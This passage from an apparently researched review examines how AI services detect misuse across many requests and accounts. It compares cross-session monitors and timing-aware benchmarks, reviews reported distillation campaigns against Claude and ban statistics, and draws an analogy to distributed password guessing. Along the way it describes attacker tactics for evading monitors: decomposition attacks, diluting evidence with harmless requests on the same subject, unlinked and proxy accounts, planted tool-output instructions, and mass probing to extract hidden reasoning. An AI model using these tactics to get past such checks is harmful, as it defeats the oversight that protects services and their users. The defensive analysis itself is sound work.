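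The researchers compared three methods on 336 scenarios, using Gemini 3.5 Flash, a 2026 model, throughout. Judging each session separately caught 45% of attacks. Keeping a record of the 20 most suspicious messages caught 72%, and using the inventory caught 75%. Most of the gain therefore came from looking across sessions. The inventory's advantage of three percentage points over the record is small for a test of this size.

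Adding harmless sessions made little difference to any of the methods, which seems to contradict the results for the record of 30 requests. A likely reason is that the harmless material differed. *Magnet* used WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, most of which presumably had nothing to do with the two attacks in the test. Brown and colleagues used harmless questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, which are much harder to distinguish from an attack. An attacker trying to dilute the evidence would do better with harmless requests on the same subject as the attack.

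Repetition affected the record more than the inventory. Copying one session's messages 25 times reduced the share of attacks caught with the record from 59% to 43%, because the copies displaced other evidence. With the inventory, the share fell only from 73% to 66%, because obtaining the same component twice adds nothing. Each figure is based on only 100 attacks, and the results at intermediate levels of repetition rose and fell irregularly. Removing duplicates from the record would be a simple remedy, at least for exact copies.

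About 95% of the inventory's alarms were correct, but the test scenarios were balanced by design between attacks and harmless cases. If half the scenarios were attacks, about 3.6% of harmless users set off the alarm. At that rate, only about 2% of alarms would be correct on a service where one user in 1,000 was an attacker. The method can detect only attacks that the experts have already broken into components.

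All these methods require the service to know which requests came from the same user. Sun and colleagues showed that this requirement is a fundamental limit when attackers use accounts that the service cannot link. Brown and colleagues point out that switching accounts may leave traces that the service can detect.

### Raising the first flag at the right time

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* tests whether 17 monitor set-ups flag attacks in time, using about 6,200 transcripts of conversations between users and AI agents. The set-ups differ in the text they read and in what they judge. Some transcripts contain decomposition attacks, some contain instructions that an attacker planted in a tool's output, and others are harmless.

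Each monitor scores messages as the conversation proceeds. The first score to reach a threshold stops the conversation, so a single flag is enough to raise the alarm. The main results use only thresholds that stop at most 10% of harmless conversations.

The researchers define a *harm window* for each attack, which opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself and closes when the agent carries out the attacker's final goal. In one transcript of 72 messages, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag on message 1 would stop the conversation before there was any evidence of harm, while one on message 71 would come after the agent had sent stolen data to the attacker.

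AUC does not reflect this difference, because the calculation uses the highest score anywhere in the transcript. The table shows the results for decomposition attacks, with Google's Gemma 4 model as the monitor.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Attacks flagged at any time | Attacks first flagged in the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The purpose of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
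| The agent's latest action, with the conversation as context | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious quotations selected from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor with the highest AUC had the fewest first flags in the window. Nearly all the misplaced flags were too early. Many missed the window by only one message, because the monitor flagged the user's request just before the agent agreed to it. If those flags counted as timely, this monitor would do about as well as the one that judges the agent's latest action. The researchers chose the best threshold after seeing the results. When they chose it on separate data, the share of first flags in the window fell by an average of 12 percentage points.

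An early flag still prevents the attack, so it is a less serious error than a late one. But it may mean that the monitor is reacting to the subject of the conversation. The researchers inspected 21 early flags and found that they often fell on preparatory steps that did not directly cause harm. In one case, nothing in the conversation up to that point was harmful. A harmless user whose conversation began the same way might also lose access.

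A late flag counts as a missed attack. A monitor that recognized every attack, but only at the last message, could have a perfect AUC without preventing any harm. Late flags still have some value because the service can suspend the account or warn a victim, so a test should report them separately from flags that arrive in time.

In the tests with planted instructions, the monitor that judged the whole conversation had an AUC of only 0.52, because the harmless transcripts also contained planted instructions, which the agent ignored. The monitor that judged the agent's latest action had an AUC of 0.985, and 95% of its first flags fell in the window. A service that counts flags per user should prefer a monitor that judges actions, or it may penalize customers for instructions that someone else planted in their email.

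Stopping 10% of harmless conversations would be unacceptable on most services. On a service with 100,000 harmless conversations a day, 10,000 customers could lose their work. When the limit was 2% of harmless conversations, five of the six main results for Gemma 4 had no usable threshold, because too many harmless conversations received the highest possible score.

Waiting for several flagged conversations before flagging a user would reduce false alarms. Suppose a monitor flags 10% of harmless conversations and 94% of attacks, and a user has 20 conversations. To keep the chance of flagging a harmless user below 0.1%, the service would have to wait for eight flagged conversations, even if the flags were independent. That could catch a persistent attacker but would be far too slow to stop someone who needed only one successful conversation. The benchmark treats each conversation separately,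 so it does not test this approach.

Brown and colleagues also tested how early the monitor that groups requests across accounts detects an attack, by counting the steps an attacker completed before the monitor refused a harmful request. With 100 times as much harmless traffic as attack traffic, the monitor caught 85% of attacks and wrongly refused a request in 4.3% of harmless conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation separately interrupted 9.0% of harmless ones when set to catch as many attacks. The grouping monitor also detected attacks about 30% earlier, but its advantage narrowed as the volume of harmless traffic became very large.

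### Simulated users and real traffic

Language models wrote much of the test material, so a detector may recognize a model's style instead of harmful content. Waibl and colleagues noticed this when a small model from the company Mistral scored about 97% in their first test, far ahead of the other detectors. Another Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts. After a different model reworded them, the Mistral detector's score fell to 94%, while the other detectors' scores barely changed.

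*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* has a similar risk, because one Gemma 4 model wrote all the new agent messages and simulated tool outputs and also served as a monitor. Monitors based on other models gave similar results, so Gemma did not simply recognize its own writing. But all the monitors read Gemma's text, which may be more uniform than the output of real agents and tools. Another model chose the message at which each decomposition attack became harmful, and a second model chose the same message in only 27 of 40 transcripts, so some "early" flags may be early only by one model's judgement.

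The simulated harmless users differ from real customers in ways that both raise and lower the number of false alarms. Brown and colleagues gave every harmless user a random selection of questions about hazardous subjects. Most real users never ask such questions, so they should be easier to clear than the simulated ones. But the random selection also spreads suspicious-looking requests evenly among users, while in real traffic, flags on harmless requests cluster on customers such as security firms. The tests therefore can't measure how often the same harmless customers would repeatedly set off the alarm.

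Simulated attackers are also more predictable than real ones. A real attacker may give up after a refusal, switch to another company's model or return months later. The experiments measure histories in requests, messages and sessions instead of days, so they provide little evidence about how long a service must keep records to catch an attacker who returns later.

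## What AI companies have reported from real attacks

In February 2026, Anthropic reported three campaigns to copy the abilities of its Claude models by training other models on Claude's answers. It attributed the campaigns to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, but the three companies differed widely. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, each averaged at least 3,400 exchanges, while the accounts of the other two companies averaged fewer than 600. Anthropic did not give separate account numbers for DeepSeek and MiniMax, or the dates needed to work out a daily rate.

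### What gave the campaigns away

Most of the signs Anthropic describes are visible only when a service compares many requests or accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic with identical patterns and coordinated timing. Across the campaigns, prompts had repetitive structures and focused on a few abilities that are valuable for training, such as coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

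Attackers can obscure the links between their accounts. Moonshot used several types of account and several routes to the model, which made its campaign harder to recognize as one operation. Many attackers also buy access from proxy services that resell it through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

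This mixing means that even a single account may represent more than one user. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an account that was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. It exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

The content of the requests can also look ordinary. The same report describes a network of fake dating apps whose operator used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 users. Claude produced about 2.4 million messages in two weeks. The instructions resembled those for a normal role-play app, and no exchange revealed the fraud. A per-input detector would therefore have had little to flag, although the model's reasoning did identify the harm in a few sampled cases.

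### Larger campaigns later in 2026

Anthropic attributed further copying campaigns to seven Chinese companies between February and September. The largest, attributed to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges from May to July. Anthropic gave an earlier count of Alibaba's traffic in a June letter to two US senators, described in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. The table shows the cases with enough information to calculate a daily average.

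| Company and period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 13 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 26 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | 280 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | almost 3 million | over 3,500 | 860 |

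The busiest accounts would fill a window of 1,000 inputs in little more than a day, but an average Moonshot account would take about six months. A limit on each account's volume might catch the busiest accounts, but it would miss the average Moonshot account.

Moonshot's requests would also have been hard to recognize by content. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges to train its models. The customers were asking for help with their own work, so the harm depended on who kept the answers. Sun and colleagues found that decomposition attacks are also hard to recognize by content.

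In one case, Anthropic reports, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors instead of sending the requests itself. No alarm on SenseTime's accounts could have detected this, because the requests came from users of intermediaries that logged and sold the conversations.

Another case looks much better suited to counting. Before a larger attack, one company sent over 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority. If each rejection counted as a flag and Anthropic could link the accounts involved, any of the sequential tests described earlier would have raised an alarm within the first few dozen requests. Anthropic does not say when it noticed the requests, but the attacker had time to find methods that worked and use them in the larger attack.

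The two counts of Alibaba's traffic also suggest that detecting a campaign does not necessarily stop it. The June letter reported 28.8 million exchanges up to 5 June, and the September report gave 151 million from May to July. At least 122 million exchanges therefore either happened after 5 June or were missing from the first count. If they happened later, Anthropic knew about the campaign but did not stop it quickly, and if they were missed, its initial investigation found only part of the attack.

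### Disputes over who was responsible

An alarm can show that accounts are working together without showing who controls them. Anthropic said it had high confidence in its February attributions, which it based on internet addresses, request metadata, technical infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's public product plans. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence because Anthropic has not published the records.

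The Chinese government has rejected similar accusations from US officials, who said in July that Moonshot had copied American models to build Kimi K3. The Ministry of Commerce replied that US accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, according to the translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reported that Moonshot had not publicly responded by 23 July.

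Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's September report, according to *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (Internazionale, 2026). It had not replied to a Chinese state newspaper in June either. That newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's technology. Anthropic later named SenseTime in the September report.

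Independent researchers also objected to the claims about Kimi K3, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). They said evidence of copying was lacking, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Others doubted that Anthropic's Fable model could have been the main source for Kimi K3, because the two were released so close together. This objection concerns how much Claude's answers contributed to Kimi K3. It leaves open whether Moonshot's accounts sent the requests, which is what matters for an attack alarm.

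In September, three US security agencies supported the accusations in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba. The advisory is probably not fully independent evidence, since the agencies would have needed data from the companies under attack. The agencies write that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable for Kimi K3, but the only attempt on Fable that Anthropic describes in its September report is one by Zhipu, which gave up.

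In a February memo to a US congressional committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of conduct similar to what Anthropic has alleged, according to TechInformed.

### Bans, appeals and missing error rates

Anthropic lists repeated violations of its usage policy as one reason for banning an account, along with creating an account in an unsupported country and breaking its terms of service. The company also publishes the number of bans and appeals every six months.

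| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

The latest figures are from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The older ones are from its *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and the January 2026 edition of that page.

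Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. More attackers, more customers, better detection or a lower alarm threshold could each explain part of the rise, but it is impossible to tell from the totals which of them did. The campaigns reported in February explain very little of the rise, since their 24,000 accounts are only 0.2% of 11.4 million.

Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, or 10.6% of the number of appeals. That percentage was 4.2% in late 2024 and 3.3% in late 2025. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 0.4% of the bans were wrong. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans were wrong. The true number is probably well below that, because someone running thousands of fake accounts has less reason to appeal than a customer who has lost important work.

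The false alarm rate depends on how many harmless accounts the company monitors, so even an exact count of wrongful bans would not be enough to calculate it. If the company monitored 100 million harmless accounts, 42,000 wrongful bans over six months would be a rate of 0.04%, and 1.2 million would be 1.2%. The totals also combine bans for attacks with bans for living in a country the company doesn't serve.

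Anthropic publishes these totals without an alarm threshold or an error rate. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes its detection systems and provides more detailed data in separate templates. The report covers only certain features of the Claude.ai website and app, so any error rate in it might not apply to the programming interface that many copying campaigns used. OpenAI's developer guides do not give its thresholds either.

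Companies have good reason to keep exact thresholds secret, because an attacker who knew them could stay just below them. Error rates are less sensitive. A company could have reviewers check a random sample of bans and publish the share they found to be wrong, without revealing how many flags led to each ban.

Missed attacks are harder to count, because a company can't report an attack it didn't notice. Anthropic chose the cases in its September report because they were notable and novel, so they are not a representative sample even of the attacks it detected. Large, repetitive campaigns are also the easiest to find, so detecting all of them would be weak evidence that a company could catch an attacker who needs only a few hundred answers.

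Two companies could estimate how many attacks they miss by comparing lists of the groups they have caught. If one company identified ten groups that attacked both services, and the other had independently identified eight of them, the second company's detection rate would be roughly 80%. This estimate would be too high if both companies found the same conspicuous groups and missed the same careful ones. Staged attacks on a live service would avoid this problem, but would measure the detection rate only for attacks that the staff had thought of.

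### How much a ban costs the attacker

Chen and colleagues judged their image defence by how many accounts an attacker loses, but in the real cases attackers often replaced lost accounts quickly. Anthropic banned a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. In May, the company banned the operator of a platform that gave biologists in unsupported countries access to Claude. The operator returned within days and was using new subscriptions under fresh identities within weeks.

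Some of that platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with "zero data retention", an arrangement for customers who do not want their inputs stored. This protects confidential work but also removes the request history needed to count suspicious inputs.

Anthropic now tries to attribute proxy accounts to an organisation and act against the whole group instead of banning accounts one at a time. It can also require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. These measures make new accounts harder to get, as Sun and colleagues recommend, and give wrongly suspected customers a way to keep access.

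*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes a way to include this burden in a risk estimate. The paper describes a hypothetical developer, so it offers a plan for an evaluation, not results from one. The developer's classifiers block harmful requests and record each incident. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, and further ones lead to a warning and then a ban. The most serious cases lead to human review and a report to the police.

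To measure how well these safeguards work, the developer pays a *red team* to try to get past them and obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. When the system would have banned a tester, it notifies them instead, and the developer adds a penalty to the time they have spent. Real bans would waste the testers' time and make the results erratic. A second team measures how long it takes to regain access after a ban. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team cannot try, such as using stolen identities.

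The developer then uses the combined time to estimate how much the safeguards delay a real attacker:

p_after(r/Q + E(r)) = p_before(r/Q).

Here r is the number of harmful requests, Q is how many an attacker would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time needed to evade the safeguards, including bans. The function p_before gives an attacker's chance of success after a certain time without the safeguards, and p_after gives the chance with them.

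For example, suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and would ask for five a day, which takes 20 days without safeguards. A tester spends ten days finding ways to get the same answers and would have been banned four times. If each ban delays the attacker by three days, E is 10 + 4 × 3 = 22 days, and the attack takes 42 days instead of 20. An attacker who gives up after 30 days would fail. But if the attacker had spare accounts ready and lost only an hour per ban, the bans would add only four hours, and the attack would take just over 30 days.

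To turn delay into risk, the developer estimates how many people attempt an attack each year, how much time they are willing to spend and how much damage a success would cause. The risk is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the expected number of attempts, D the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) the chance of success after t days and f(t) the distribution of the time that attackers invest. The developer calculates this with and without the AI model available, and the difference is the risk that the model adds.

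Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that these inputs are highly uncertain. They also limit the example to novices with less than $30,000, so it is not contradicted by how quickly a large company replaces its accounts. The operator who returned within days is more worrying, though that was also a business. The method works poorly if an attacker needs only a few answers, because repeated flags and bans then have little chance to delay the attack.

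The calculation also leaves out harmless users. Lowering the threshold for a ban would delay the attacker more and reduce the estimated risk, even if it banned thousands of harmless users by mistake. A developer using this method would need a separate limit on wrongful bans.

### Eight years of distributed password guessing

Password guessing is the subject of one of the few field studies that publish both a threshold and a count of false alarms. Attackers have long spread their guesses over many computers to keep any one of them from being banned. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) describes 216 login attempts over 32 hours from 138 addresses, fewer than two per address.

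Javed and Paxson (2013, *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*) looked for password-guessing attacks spread across many computers. They used eight years of records from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US research centre with about 4,000 employees and visitors. They first removed the obvious attackers, which were computers with at least 20 failed logins to one server in an hour and no successful ones. This left the attacks that a separate counter for each computer would miss.

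They then counted failed logins across the whole site in groups of 100 attempts. Legitimate users failed about seven times per group, with a standard deviation of 4.24. The researchers applied a CUSUM test:

new score = max(0, old score + failures in this group − 12).

The alarm threshold was 20. In normal traffic, the score fell by five per group on average and stayed near zero. An attack that added ten failures per group would raise the score by five per group and trigger the alarm after about five groups, or 50 guesses. The site had about 500 logins a day, so this would take roughly a day.

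The test found dozens of distributed attacks, one of which lasted about a month and a half. A few attackers correctly guessed a password. According to Javed and Paxson, a detector that evaluated each computer separately would have missed all of the attacks.

The harmless failures came in clusters. People who have forgotten their password tend to fail several times in a row, and some make more mistakes than others. The standard deviation was 4.24, but it would have been 2.55 if the failures had been independent. The formula used earlier gives a correlation of about 0.018 between any two logins in a group, higher than the 0.01 in the running example. A beta-binomial distribution fitted the data much better than a binomial one.

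Even the better model underestimated false alarms. It predicted one per 3,720 groups. At five groups a day, that is one every two years, or about four in eight years. The paper gives the expected number as 16, apparently because the researchers mistook one alarm every two years for two a year. The alarm sounded 12 times on data from which they had removed attacks as well as they could, which is three times the corrected prediction but fewer than the paper's. The model probably predicted too few because it allowed for clustering within a group of 100 logins but not between successive groups. The researchers had also fitted it to only the first four years.

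Detecting an attack is harder for an AI service than for a login system. Nearly every wrong password guess produces a failed login, so the hit rate is close to 100%, but a request sent to copy a model may look like any other request. Fifty guesses are also much easier to notice among 500 logins a day than 50 such requests would be among millions.

AI companies might still benefit from investigating in the order that Javed and Paxson did. They first detected an attack in the combined traffic, then looked for computers that had tried the same usernames or servers. They discarded about three quarters of the alarms because a single computer had caused each one. Much of the remaining work was manual, but each alarm had narrowed the search to a particular period.

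About half of the large attacks had also hit other sites, and on average around 70% of the attacking computers appeared at more than one site during the same period. These figures support the NSA, CISA and FBI's recommendation that AI companies compare suspicious activity across services, because attackers deliberately divide their traffic between providers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about copying attempts, according to Music Business Worldwide, although Anthropic believes that antitrust law makes this harder.

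Sharing can also spread mistakes, since a customer wrongly identified by one company could lose access to several. The agencies' advice to subtly alter answers to suspected copiers could also harm customers who are wrongly suspected. They may never find out that they are getting slightly worse answers, so they may not know to appeal, as they could if they lost their account.
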